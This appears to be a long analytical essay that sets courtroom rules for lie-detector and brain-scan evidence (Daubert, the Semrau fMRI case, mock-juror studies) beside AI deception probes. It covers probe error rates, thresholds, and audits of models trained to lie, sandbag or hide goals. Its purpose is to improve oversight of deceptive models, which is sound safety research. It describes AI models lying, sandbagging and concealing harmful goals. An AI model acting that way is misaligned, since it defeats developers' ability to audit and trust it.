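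It is therefore unclear whether the scans helped him. They could also have hurt him, since a juror may see evidence of an incurable condition as a reason to fear the person who has it. The scans also showed his brain about 25 years after the murder.

Langleben and Moriarty thought in 2012 that a defendant might use the same route to introduce a lie detection scan, for example to show that his remorse was sincere. But they also cite a capital case in which an appeal court upheld the exclusion of polygraph evidence at sentencing. The constitutional right covers relevant evidence, but a judge can decide that a test is too unreliable to be relevant.

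### Which objections apply to AI models

These rulings rest on three separate objections, often mixed together in one opinion.

| Objection | Rulings that relied on it | Counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The test is unreliable | *Frye*, *Scheffer*, *Wilson*, the Smith case | Direct |
| The test intrudes on the jury's role | Four justices in *Scheffer*, *Wilson* | Partial |
| The test violates the person's rights | *Selvi*, the 2025 Indian ruling | None for the model under current law |

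The objection about reliability applies to AI probes with little change. Anyone asked to trust a probe can ask how often it is wrong, and on what kinds of models and lies. The *Frye* problem of choosing the relevant field also applies, because researchers who build probes may accept a method that statisticians or other interpretability researchers do not. Rules like New Mexico's would require a developer that cites its most reassuring probe to disclose every other probe it tried.

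The objection about the jury applies only partly to reading AI internals. When a developer's safety team decides whether to release a model, the law does not reserve the question of honesty for ordinary citizens. But the team could still let a score labelled "honest" replace its judgement instead of informing it. Kennedy's answer to Thomas applies here too. If the people deciding are competent and someone explains the probe's error rates to them, the danger of undue influence is a reason to present the score carefully rather than to withhold it. If an AI system's reply became an issue in an ordinary trial, a jury would decide, and a judge could raise the original objection.

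The third objection doesn't apply to the model itself, because the law gives it no right to silence or personal liberty, but it does give rights to people connected with the model. Activations recorded during a conversation may reveal what a user wrote, and a developer may claim that a probe or the model's weights are trade secrets. These are reasons to control who sees the readings and how, but they don't protect the model from being read.

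Courts resisted polygraphs partly out of concern for juries and for the rights of suspects, so their resistance is not evidence that every internal reading is inaccurate. The reasoning in *Selvi* would forbid the police to use even a perfect lie detector on an unwilling suspect, but nothing in these rulings would stop a developer from using an equally good one on a model.

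## The Daubert factors applied to a brain scan and to an AI deception probe

When a judge in an American federal court has to decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough to admit, the starting point is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a lawsuit over whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court made trial judges gatekeepers. Before a jury hears an expert, the judge must decide whether the testimony has a reliable foundation and bears on the case. The Court listed four factors that usually matter:

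- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether researchers have published it and submitted it to peer review
- how often it gives wrong results, and what standards control its use
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

Evidence need not satisfy a set number of the factors, and a judge may weigh them differently in different cases. General acceptance, which was the whole test under *Frye*, is now one of several factors.

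Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the judge to find that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the opinion reliably applies those methods to the case. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has explicitly required the side offering the expert to show that it is more likely than not that all of these requirements are met. That was already the standard of proof, but Judge Furman (2026), who chairs the federal committee on evidence rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had treated the requirements as questions of weight, letting the jury hear the expert and decide how much to believe.

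The burden of proof applies to the method and its use, not to the result. A judge who finds that a lie detector is probably reliable has not found that a witness who passed it is probably honest.

### A proposed rule for AI evidence

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on an AI system. It does not clearly cover output that a lawyer offers without an expert, for example through someone who ran a facial recognition program but does not know how it works. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant committed the crime.

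The committee proposed a new Federal Rule 707 to close this gap. The proposal is unrelated to Military Rule 707, the polygraph ban that the Supreme Court upheld in *Scheffer*. In May 2025 the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. As quoted by Law360, the published text applied the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, but exempted the output of basic scientific instruments. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad.

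Rule 707 is still only a proposal and may never become law. In May 2026 the committee rewrote it but did not send it forward. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert after all. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that expert panellists at an October committee meeting struggled to distinguish AI output from that of ordinary software. By early November, officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

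The committee's draft note is still useful because it lists what a judge should check, including whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether others can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless validation studies establish a low error rate. A linear probe would probably need that exception, because anyone can check the arithmetic behind its score, but it is much harder to explain why its weights should track lying.

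### Three scans of one defendant

Lorne Semrau owned two companies that sent psychiatrists to nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. Prosecutors accused him of billing the government's health insurance programmes under codes for more expensive services than his psychiatrists had recorded. In Mississippi, from July 2003, the recorded code paid $23 and the billed code paid $45. They also accused him of charging separately for tests of involuntary movement that belonged in an ordinary visit. Semrau said the codes were confusing and he had acted in good faith, so the case depended largely on his intent.

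In late 2009 Semrau's lawyer contacted Steven Laken of Cephos, the fMRI company. The two men wrote the questions about the charges together, including "Did you bill CPT Code 99312 to cheat or defraud Medicare?" The prosecutors did not know about the test, so they could not propose questions or watch. In the scanner, Semrau saw an instruction to lie or tell the truth with each question about the charges. He also answered neutral baseline questions, such as whether it was Tuesday.

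Laken met Semrau at six in the morning on 30 December and ran two scans of about 16 minutes each. Semrau passed the scan about billing codes and failed the one about movement tests. He said afterwards that he was very tired and had trouble reading all the questions, so Laken suggested repeating the failed scan later in the day, with shorter questions. Semrau passed the repeat scan on the evening of 12 January. The jury never heard about the scans and reached its verdicts after a twelve-day trial.

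| Scan | Laken's finding | Verdict on those charges |
|---|---|---|
| Billing codes, 30 December | Not deceptive | Guilty on three counts, otherwise acquitted |
| Movement tests, 30 December | Deceptive | Acquitted |
| Movement tests, 12 January | Not deceptive | Acquitted |

The verdicts cannot serve as ground truth, because an acquittal does not prove that someone was honest. Still, the results from 30 December hardly support the method, since Semrau failed the test on the charges of which he was acquitted and passed the test on those for which he was convicted and imprisoned.

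Laken blamed the failure partly on fatigue, but Semrau had also mentioned some fatigue after the scan he passed. Under cross-examination, Laken acknowledged that fatigue could have made the earlier result inaccurate too.

Laken's other reason was that, according to his report, a fail from someone who claims to be telling the truth is accurate only 6 per cent of the time. The figure came from a study in which the scan correctly classified only 6 per cent of honest people, which is not the same as the share of fails that are accurate. Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified against the scans, said the figure did not justify Laken's claim. If 94 per cent of honest people fail, all liars fail, and a person is 50 per cent likely to be lying before the scan, a fail raises that chance to about 52 per cent. The failed scan was therefore nearly worthless as evidence against Semrau, but it was not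 evidence in his favour.

The same figures make Semrau's passes hard to explain. If honest people pass 6 per cent of the time, and errors on separate scans are independent, an honest person has about a 1 per cent chance of passing at least two of three scans. A liar should be even less likely to pass two. Semrau passed two, so the error rates Laken relied on probably did not apply to him.

### The magistrate's report, factor by factor

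Magistrate Judge Tu Pham held a two-day hearing and wrote a 43-page report in 2010, which the trial judge adopted in full. According to the Sixth Circuit, Pham found that researchers could test the theories behind fMRI lie detection, that they had done so to some extent in the laboratory, and that the theories had been through some peer review. The prosecution apparently did not contest these findings, though it pointed out that most of the supporting research came from Laken.

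The error rate factor counted against Semrau. Pham thought the error rates were unclear even in the laboratory, and he found no known rate for real cases. Imrey had testified that Laken's rates were based on almost no data, collected in circumstances unlike those of Semrau's scans.

The brain scan failed the Daubert factors on standards and general acceptance largely because nobody had presented research on how the brain responds when someone facing prison answers questions about conduct from years earlier. Without such research, there were no established standards for testing a defendant like Semrau, and scientists had little basis for accepting the results.

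Semrau was 63, while the people in Laken's studies were all between 18 and 50. Laken had assumed that age would not matter because he had seen no effect of it among his younger volunteers, but he admitted that nobody knew how well the scan would work at 63. Semrau was also given a third scan, though none of Laken's studies seems to have used a retest to settle conflicting results. Pham wondered whether a fourth scan would have found Semrau deceptive again.

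### The appeal and Rule 403

On appeal, Semrau argued that Pham had invented the distinction between the laboratory and the real world. The Sixth Circuit disagreed in 2012, noting that the paper on the sabotage experiment, which Laken had worked on, drew the same distinction. The court went further than Pham by doubting whether anyone could test the method on real lies, because only Semrau knew whether he was lying. That doubt is fair in a dispute over what someone intended, but too pessimistic for some crimes, where a recording or a urine sample can later settle the matter.

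The court held that Rule 403 was a separate and sufficient ground for excluding the scans. The rule lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value. The prosecution had no chance to take part in the test. The evidence's only use would also have been to make Semrau seem credible, in a trial where credibility was central.

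The court's other reason was that Laken's result covered all the answers together. He could not say whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully, and he agreed that Semrau might have lied on some of the most important ones. He also could not say how many lies a person could tell and still pass. The jury had to judge dozens of separate acts over several years, so an overall result of "not deceptive" would have helped little. That result was also compatible with the convictions, since the jury found Semrau guilty on only three counts.

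Even an accurate scan would have shown only what Semrau believed when Laken tested him. The disputed bills were at least five years old by then, and Laken acknowledged that no research existed on the effect of a long-held lie.

The court accepted that the Rule 403 balance might shift toward admitting fMRI lie detection as the science improved. It could not consider studies published after the trial judge's decision.

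### The same factors applied to one probe

The probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025 does better than the brain scans on the testing factor, at least for instructed lies, because other teams have tried it on many models. For uninstructed lies, researchers face the difficulty the court described, because they can't be sure what the model believed.

The probe also does well on publication, because its released code let other researchers find a discrepancy in how it set its threshold.

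The probe scores every token of a reply and averages the scores. The published method sets the threshold at the level that 1 per cent of everyday replies exceed. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all these replies and used the level that 1 per cent of *tokens* exceeded. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the reported detection rate of 96 per cent only by using the code's threshold. With the threshold described in the published method, the rate was 73.2 per cent.

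The two ways of setting a threshold can give very different results. Suppose 98 of 100 everyday replies have 500 tokens each, all with low scores, and the other two have 5 tokens each, all with high scores. The ten high-scoring tokens make up only 0.02 per cent of the pool, so the pooled threshold will be low and the probe will wrongly flag both short replies, giving a false positive rate of 2 per cent instead of 1. Whatever caused the difference in the actual data, the lower detection rate after the correction implies that the original threshold was too lenient, and that the 96 per cent detection rate came with a false positive rate above the stated 1 per cent.

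The table shows the effect of the correction for a reply that had a 50 per cent chance of being a lie beforehand, assuming a 1 per cent false positive rate in both cases.

| | As reported | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught | 96 per cent | 73.2 per cent |
| Lies missed | 4 per cent | 26.8 per cent |
| Chance of a lie if the probe flags the reply | 99.0 per cent | 98.7 per cent |
| Chance of a lie if it does not | 3.9 per cent | 21.3 per cent |

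The correction hardly changes the value of a flag, but it makes an all-clear much weaker, and a developer arguing that a model is safe will mostly be relying on all-clears. On the reported figures, a single all-clear would have been enough to make a reply 95 per cent likely to be honest, but on the corrected figures it falls well short of that. The 73.2 per cent also comes from one dataset of role-play scenarios, so it is not a general detection rate.

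### A threshold set on everyday replies

The false positive rate of 1 per cent applies to a model's replies to everyday instructions, but an investigator needs to know how often the probe flags honest replies to the kind of question under investigation.

Suppose the scores of everyday replies follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is set at 2.33, which 1 per cent of them exceed. Now suppose that in a new setting the spread is the same and lies score 1 point higher than honest replies on average. The AUROC is then 0.76, even if the topic or style of the conversation moves every score up or down by the same amount. But because the threshold stays at 2.33, such a shift can greatly change how many replies are classified as lies.

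| Average score of honest replies | Average score of lies | Lies flagged | Honest replies flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 per cent | 0.04 per cent | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.54 |
| 2 | 3 | 75 per cent | 37 per cent | 0.69 |

If the scores move down, the probe flags almost nothing, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the model is honest. This may be roughly what happened when Cooney and colleagues told a model to deny knowing the user's gender. The probe's AUROC was 0.68, so it could still rank the replies somewhat, but its balanced accuracy was 0.50, which is chance level. If the scores move up, the probe flags more than a third of honest replies as deceptive.

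Investigators can reduce this problem by setting the threshold on honest replies from the same setting. If a model denies knowing the user's gender, for example, they could use its honest answers about the user's age. Polygraph examiners use comparison questions for a similar purpose. Both comparisons will mislead if the topic under investigation, such as gender, raises the score for some reason other than lying.

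The probe does poorly on the standards factor because no agreed procedure exists for choosing the layer, the training examples or the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter the share of lies caught.

Whether researchers accept the probe depends on how it would be used. Cooney and colleagues think such detectors could plausibly be one tool among many in an audit, but they don't think current ones can support confident claims about a model's beliefs. A judge applying *Daubert* could make the same distinction, because evidence has to be reliable for the purpose it is offered for. The probe might be good enough to justify a closer look at a model but far too weak to establish that the model has no hidden goal.

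### A checklist for internal readings

The problems with Semrau's scans and the probe suggest conditions that an internal reading should meet before anyone relies on it in an important decision. Several of these conditions also appear in the draft note to Rule 707.

1. Fix the protocol in advance, including the questions, the scoring, the threshold and the grounds for a retest.
2. Disclose every run, including failures, and every other probe or setting tried.
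3. Let the other side set some of the questions and observe the test.
4. Use error rates from similar cases, which for AI means the same version of the model and the same kind of lie, and report how many cases they come from.
5. Set the threshold on honest answers from the same setting.
6. State exactly which answer or claim the result covers.
7. Give independent evaluators enough access to check the method and the code.
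8. Keep records that would let someone else reproduce the result.

A fixed protocol would have prevented the argument over Semrau's third scan. Under a protocol in which a complaint of fatigue invalidated a scan, Laken would have had to discard both scans from 30 December. Otherwise, the failed result would have counted.

An AI model has no opposing lawyer, so someone has to take that role when the questions are set, such as an outside evaluator or a company team whose job is to argue against release. They should keep their questions secret until the test, since a developer could otherwise train the model on them, even by accident.

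Stating what a result covers matters for probes as well as scans. The Goldowsky-Dill probe averages over a whole reply, so it can miss one false sentence in a long answer. When it finds no deception, that result is no more specific than Laken's finding that Semrau was truthful overall.

This checklist applies Rule 702 only by analogy. The rule governs expert testimony in federal courts, so a company deciding whether to release a model does not have to follow it. A probe could meet every condition and still miss a quarter of all lies. The conditions would reveal that error rate, but someone would still have to decide whether it was acceptable.

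### Uneven gatekeeping

Judges are often criticized for applying the *Daubert* factors unevenly. Furman's explanation of the 2023 amendment supports this criticism, since many courts had been letting juries decide questions that judges were supposed to settle. Judges have also often been lenient with familiar methods such as firearms comparison, which PCAST found to lack foundational validity.

The *Daubert* factors give no rule for deciding when a disputed error rate is serious enough to exclude evidence, and the Sixth Circuit has ruled both ways. Soon after *Daubert*, it approved the use of DNA evidence even though the other side had challenged the error rates, and remarked that every useful new development must have its first day in court. Semrau relied on that decision and lost, partly because Imrey had challenged Laken's error rates. Both outcomes are defensible, since DNA analysis had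 much stronger scientific support than brain-scan lie detection.

A developer applying the checklist to its own probe would have the same freedom. It could decide, for example, that trivia questions were similar enough to questions about a hidden goal. To limit this freedom, it could commit beforehand to maximum error rates and a minimum number of test cases, and let an outside evaluator decide which cases count as similar.

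## Experiments on how brain evidence sways judges and jurors

When judges exclude lie-detector evidence, it is often partly because they expect jurors to give it too much weight. Four justices in *Scheffer* made this argument about polygraphs, and Rule 403 lets judges exclude evidence that is likely to mislead. Brain scans add another worry, because a coloured picture of a brain can look like a photograph of thought. Langleben and Moriarty could not rule out that vivid images would sway jurors who did not understand the statistics behind them. Psychologists can test these predictions about how jurors behave.

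### The picture and the words

Much of the worry about images comes from three experiments in *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008). In the first, 156 students each read short news articles about invented brain-imaging studies, one with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with text only. One article claimed that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, a reverse inference of the kind Poldrack criticised. The students rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning in each article made sense, and they gave the highest ratings to the articles with brain images.

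In the second experiment, with 128 students, a brain image did slightly better than an equally colourful map of brain activity that was harder to recognise as a brain. This result is weaker than it looks because it reaches the usual 5 per cent threshold only with a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.07.

In their third experiment, McCabe and Castel gave 108 students a real BBC article headed "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals" and asked how strongly they agreed that brain imaging could be used as a lie detector. Students who saw the article with a brain image agreed more than those who saw it without one, by about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale.

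McCabe and Castel described their effects as small to medium, but other academics later cited the work as proof that brain images are extremely misleading. A team in New Zealand and Australia tried to build on the third experiment but had trouble getting the basic effect, so they repeated the experiment ten times with 1,971 people. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) combined the new results with the original ones and estimated that the image raised agreement by 0.07 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), equivalent to 7 readers in 100 moving one step up the scale. In four of the ten experiments, people who saw the image agreed slightly less.

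The team wondered whether people had become more sceptical about neuroscience since 2008, so they repeated another well-known experiment, in which Weisberg and colleagues had found that people were more satisfied with a bad explanation of a psychological finding if it included irrelevant statements about the brain. The team found the same effect. Across their five new experiments and the original, these statements raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. Relative to how much people's ratings varied, that is roughly four times the effect of the image.

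The words seem to matter more than the picture. The BBC article was already about brain research, and Michael and colleagues suggest that its text may have persuaded readers before the picture could add anything.

Criticism also seems to matter more than the picture. Five of the ten experiments used a version of the article with about 100 extra words of experts criticising its claims. Among people who saw no image, average agreement was 2.87 without the criticism and 2.60 with it. This drop of 0.27 is almost four times the effect of the image. However, the comparison is between separate experiments with different participants, so some of the drop may have another cause.

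Experiments with mock jurors, who read or watch a case and imagine they are on the jury, also found that images had little effect. Schweitzer and colleagues (2011), in *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense*, ran four experiments about a defendant who claimed he had not meant to harm his victim. Adding brain images to an expert's spoken testimony about neuroscience did not change verdicts, recommended sentences or how much the jurors blamed the defendant. The jurors found the neuroscience more convincing than a clinical psychologist's evidence that the defendant had trouble controlling his actions, but their verdicts did not differ.

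Aono, Yaffe and Kober (2019), in *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, reviewed the wider research and agreed that brain images have no special power to persuade. They also pointed out that some experiments compare a condition with both neuroscientific testimony and images to one with no neuroscience. Any difference between the two could come from the testimony, the images or both.

If this is right, judges who admit the testimony but exclude the pictures, as the judge at Brian Dugan's sentencing did, may be excluding the less influential part of the evidence.

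### A lie detector in an imaginary murder trial

Aono and colleagues left out studies of lie detection, where the results look different. In *The influence of FMRI lie detection evidence on juror decision-making*, McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2011) had 330 people read a summary of a murder trial. The defendant was accused of killing his estranged wife and her lover, and the evidence against him was ambiguous. In some versions, an expert also testified that a test had shown he was lying when he denied the killings. The test was a polygraph, an fMRI scan or a thermal camera that measured the temperature of his face.

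Of the students who read about an unchallenged fMRI scan, 76 per cent found Givens guilty, according to *Brain scans could influence jurors more than other forms of evidence* (Jarrett, 2011). Between 47 and 53 per cent did so in the versions with a polygraph, a thermal camera or no lie detector. In a fifth version, cross-examination included a warning about the fMRI evidence's reliability, and the share of guilty verdicts was about the same as with no lie detector. If the students were evenly divided among the five versions, about 66 read each one, and the true effect of the unchallenged scan could plausibly be between 10 and 42 percentage points.

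The students did not necessarily give the scan too much weight, because a modest change in belief can change many verdicts if many jurors are close to the point at which they would convict. Suppose half would convict without the scan, and the natural logarithm of each juror's odds of guilt follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the sabotage experiment, a positive scan multiplied the odds of guilt by 1.5. If every juror applied that factor, 66 per cent would convict. For 76 per cent to convict, jurors would have to multiply the odds by about 2, which is only moderately too high. If the standard deviation were 2, they would have to multiply the odds by about 4.

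The students' different responses to the brain scan and the polygraph are harder to defend. Those who read that Givens had failed a polygraph convicted him about as often as those who read about no test, so students appear to have trusted the brain scan more. Yet the polygraph has the better record. In the National Research Council's screening example, which was admittedly optimistic, a failed test multiplied the odds of lying by 5.

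They had little information to judge by, because the summary gave no error rates. *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Jury Decision Making* (Smethurst, Wilson and Collins, 2015) reprints the testimony, in which the expert compared Givens's response when he denied the murders with his response to questions about things like his date of birth. Almost anyone would react more strongly to an accusation of murder than to a question about a birthday. Neither the scan nor the polygraph in this story deserved much weight, and a competent defence lawyer could have quickly explained why.

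The effect of cross-examination is the most useful result for courts, because it suggests that jurors will discount a scan if someone tells them what is wrong with it. But cross-examination seems to have removed nearly all of the scan's influence, so the experiment doesn't show whether jurors can give a somewhat informative test some weight but not too much. Langleben and Moriarty are fairly optimistic about this, because research on DNA evidence suggests that jurors who are told the probability of a chance match do not necessarily overvalue the evidence.

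### When the jurors discuss the case

The students in the murder experiment gave their verdicts alone, whereas real jurors have to discuss the evidence. Smethurst and colleagues used the same story in a pilot study with 32 students. Each student first gave a verdict. Groups of two to six students who had read the same version then discussed the case for up to an hour and had to agree on a verdict. The counts below were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

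| Version | Guilty before discussion | Guilty in the group's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 4 of 12 students | 2 of 12 |
| Polygraph | 7 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| No lie detector | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

This time the fMRI version produced the fewest guilty verdicts and the polygraph the most. Before the discussion, the differences could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.37). Afterwards they were statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the test counted 32 separate verdicts even though the members of each group had been told to agree. It should have counted each group's shared verdict as one result. Goldfine and colleagues found a similar mistake in the EEG study of patients in a vegetative state.

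The pilot is therefore too small to contradict the earlier experiment, but it suggests that discussion might favour the initial majority's view. In all three versions, the verdicts moved towards what most of the students had thought at the start. Smethurst and colleagues cite research in which the initial majority's preference matched the final verdict in about 90 per cent of cases. If most jurors overrate a scan before discussion, talking could make the problem worse. It could also help if one juror remembers the cross-examination and the others have forgotten it.

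### Judges sentencing a man with psychopathy

Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012), in *The double-edged sword*, asked 181 state trial judges across the United States to sentence a man in a hypothetical case based on a real one. Every judge learned that the man had been diagnosed with psychopathy, and some also read expert testimony about its biological cause.

As at Dugan's sentencing, evidence of a biological cause could shorten the sentence by making the man seem less to blame, or lengthen it by making him seem permanently dangerous. On average, the biological testimony reduced the sentence by about 8 per cent, from 13.93 years to 12.83. It also raised the share of judges who listed at least one mitigating factor (a reason for a lighter sentence) from 29.7 to 47.8 per cent.

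The judges did not all respond alike. Just over half of those given the biological testimony still listed no mitigating factors, and 86.7 per cent of all the judges in the experiment listed aggravating ones. The average sentence would have fallen by the same 1.1 years if half the judges had taken four years off and the other half had added 1.8 years. Since each judge sentenced the man only once, either with or without the testimony, the averages cannot show how many judges became harsher because of it.

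*Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* (2019) says that researchers have struggled to find evidence of the double-edged effect, perhaps because they often rely on a single measure of punishment. A prison term reflects both how much the judge blames the defendant and how much the judge fears him, and these may affect the sentence in opposite directions.

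It is also unclear what the right sentence would have been, so the experiment shows that the testimony influenced judges but not that it misled them. Researchers can compare the weight people give a lie detector with its error rates, but no error rate determines how much a biological cause should reduce a sentence, because that depends on what punishment is for.

### What a mock trial leaves out

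In mock trials, researchers can randomly assign people to versions of a case that differ only in the evidence being studied, so they can attribute a difference in verdicts to that evidence. They cannot do this with real trials, because defendants who offer brain scans differ in many other ways from those who do not.

But a mock juror's verdict doesn't send anyone to prison. Many participants are students, and they often read a couple of pages instead of sitting through days of testimony. A short summary may exaggerate the effect of a scan because it gives jurors few other facts to remember. In a long trial, jurors could overlook the scan amid all the testimony, or the lawyers could spend two days arguing about it. There is also no fact about whether an invented defendant like Givens committed the crime, so researchers can count changed verdicts but not wrong ones.

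Appeals provide some non-experimental evidence about how judges regard neuroscience. Aono and colleagues describe Denno's review of 553 American criminal cases from 1992 to 2012 that involved neuroscience evidence. Many defendants argued on appeal that their lawyers had represented them inadequately. To win, a defendant must show a reasonable probability that better work would have changed the outcome. About 28 per cent of these claims succeeded, all but one of them partly because the lawyer had used neuroscience inadequately. In a ten-year sample of all claims of inadequate representation in California, only 4 per cent succeeded.

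Real judges evidently thought that brain evidence could have made a difference in those cases. The gap between 28 and 4 per cent probably overstates its influence, because defendants whose scans would show an abnormality are also more likely to have a serious mental illness or brain injury that their lawyers should have investigated anyway. The defence also introduced nearly all the neuroscience in Denno's cases, and prosecutors used it to argue for harsher treatment in only 7 per cent of them. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat a scan offered to show that someone was lying.

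### People who read probe scores

None of these experiments tested people who audit AI models. Auditors know more about probes than students know about brain scans, but they may still give a score the wrong weight. The human auditors in the sandbagging game seem to have relied too little on their probes, and the software agent in AuditBench seems to have relied too much on false confessions, but neither study was designed to measure this.

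Researchers could fairly easily test how probe scores affect auditors' conclusions. They could give auditors the same transcripts from a model and randomly assign them to also receive a real probe score, a random number presented as a probe score, or nothing. If the random number changed the auditors' conclusions as much as the real score did, they would be responding to the label "probe score". A fourth group could get a score from a detector that reads only the text and has the same error rates as the probe. If auditors trusted the probe more than this detector, the extra trust would come from knowing that the probe reads the model's internals, which is the closest equivalent of the brain-image effect.

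Unlike the invented case of Givens, the cases in this experiment could have a known answer, for example by using models trained to have a hidden behaviour. Researchers could also ask auditors for a probability instead of a verdict and compare it with the correct probability. On the corrected figures for Goldowsky-Dill's probe, a reply with a 50 per cent chance of being a lie still has a 21 per cent chance after the probe clears it. An auditor who knew the probe's error rates and answered 5 per cent would be trusting it too much.

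## Arguments for and against carrying these standards over to AI

Jurors may trust a brain scan too much, but they are also bad at spotting liars without one. In *Can Bad Science Be Good Evidence?* (2010), the law professor Frederick Schauer argued that courts should compare a lie detector with what judges and jurors do without one, which is mostly watch how a witness behaves. Rakoff (2026), in *Fred Schauer*, quotes his phrase for this, "the nonscience that lurks in the heads of judges and jurors". By "bad science" Schauer meant experimental work that scientists did not yet accept, rather than junk.

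The alternative, human judgment, is indeed poor. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review found that people spot lies only slightly better than chance. Welty's *Human Lie Detectors* quotes a 2005 article that found that supposed experts in the legal system score around chance, like everyone else.

Schauer also argued that the accuracy a test needs depends on the decision. In a lecture reported by the University of Virginia School of Law (*Schauer*), he took 60 per cent as a cautious estimate of fMRI's accuracy. He thought this too low to convict someone on the scan alone, but high enough to raise a reasonable doubt about guilt.

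The principle is sound, but 60 per cent accuracy would rarely be enough to change a verdict. Suppose the scan correctly classifies 60 per cent of liars and 60 per cent of honest people. If a defendant passes, the odds of guilt are divided by 1.5, so a juror who was 95 per cent sure of guilt would still be about 93 per cent sure. Only a juror already close to acquitting would change sides.

The kinds of mistakes the scan makes also matter. If half the people tested are lying, a test that flags every liar and 80 per cent of honest people is right 60 per cent of the time, and so is a test that flags 20 per cent of liars and no honest people. Passing the first test proves that a person is honest, but passing the second cuts the odds that they are lying by only a fifth.

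Rakoff defends Schauer's approach by citing the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. Scientists working in secret for the FBI developed a new way to match the spores to a laboratory sample, but the suspect killed himself before a trial. Rakoff thinks that *Frye* and *Daubert* would probably have kept the method out of court, because no outsider had tested it, but that admitting it would have been right. An AI developer investigating an incident could similarly have only a probe built for that case, with no published studies of it. The developer could still test the probe blind on replies for which it already knows the right answer before relying on the result.

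Greely and others reply that beating a poor alternative is not enough. Rakoff has some sympathy with this. Schauer's approach implied overruling *Daubert*, which Rakoff credits with keeping a lot of junk science away from juries. Jurors would also add a scan to their impressions of a witness rather than replace them, and in the imaginary murder trial an unchallenged scan led to many more guilty verdicts. The reply is less convincing when the people deciding know a test's error rates and can give it as little weight as it deserves, as a developer's safety team should be able to.

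With AI models, the alternative to an internal reading is often better than a hunch. In models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, a judge that read the written reasoning detected lies considerably better than any probe, although the way the team selected the lies gave the judge an advantage. Schauer's comparison therefore supports using probes mainly where a model writes no reasoning or where its reasoning can't be trusted.

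### Two hopes and three decisions

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one useful tool among many in an audit, even if it responds to something that only accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes.

A developer might use a detector to decide whether to start an investigation, delay a release or certify a model as safe. In the first two cases, the developer is deciding whether to act on a suspicion, and it should act if

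p > C ÷ (B + C)

where p is the probability that the suspicion is right, B is the harm that acting prevents if it is right, and C is the harm that acting does if it is wrong. If missing a hidden goal is 49 times as bad as a wasted investigation, a 2 per cent chance is enough to start one. If it is only four times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should delay the release when the chance exceeds 20 per cent.

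An audit that catches 40 per cent of models with a hidden goal and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others has a balanced accuracy of 0.65. The Did-You-Lie probe had the same median balanced accuracy on replies from models trained to lie.

| Chance of a hidden goal beforehand | After a flag | After an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 4 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 31 per cent | 7 per cent |

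A developer whose initial probability was 1 per cent should respond to a flag by investigating, but not by delaying. A developer who started at 10 per cent would already have reason to investigate, and a flag would also justify a delay. The weak hope is enough for these decisions, because a moderately informative detector can move a probability past a low threshold.

Certification depends on the strong hope. After an all-clear, the developer that initially put the chance of a hidden goal at 10 per cent still cannot claim to be 95 per cent sure that the model has none. The developer that started at 1 per cent can claim to be 99 per cent sure, but it could have claimed that before the audit. A certificate should therefore state the starting probability and the reasons for it. Otherwise readers may credit the detector with confidence that came from the developer's assumptions.

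Cooney and colleagues point out that someone could probably train a model to have harmful goals without being aware of them. Even a perfect lie detector would clear such a model, because the model would sincerely deny having those goals. A certificate therefore also needs evidence about what the model does.

But evidence about a model's beliefs can add to what its behaviour shows. A single dangerous action may be a mistake that is unlikely to recur, but evidence that the model also had a harmful goal suggests it will try again. Cooney and colleagues think the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goals in many situations, because complicated plans would otherwise be hard to carry out. If so, lie detectors are best suited to the most dangerous models, though nobody has shown that they work on such models.

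### Why a model may be easier to read than a brain

AI researchers can record every activation in a model, whereas a brain scanner picks up only an indirect trace of brain activity. They can also rerun the model from exactly the same starting point. Semrau's expert blamed a bad result on fatigue, but an AI developer could not, because a fresh copy of a model is not tired and has no memory of the last test.

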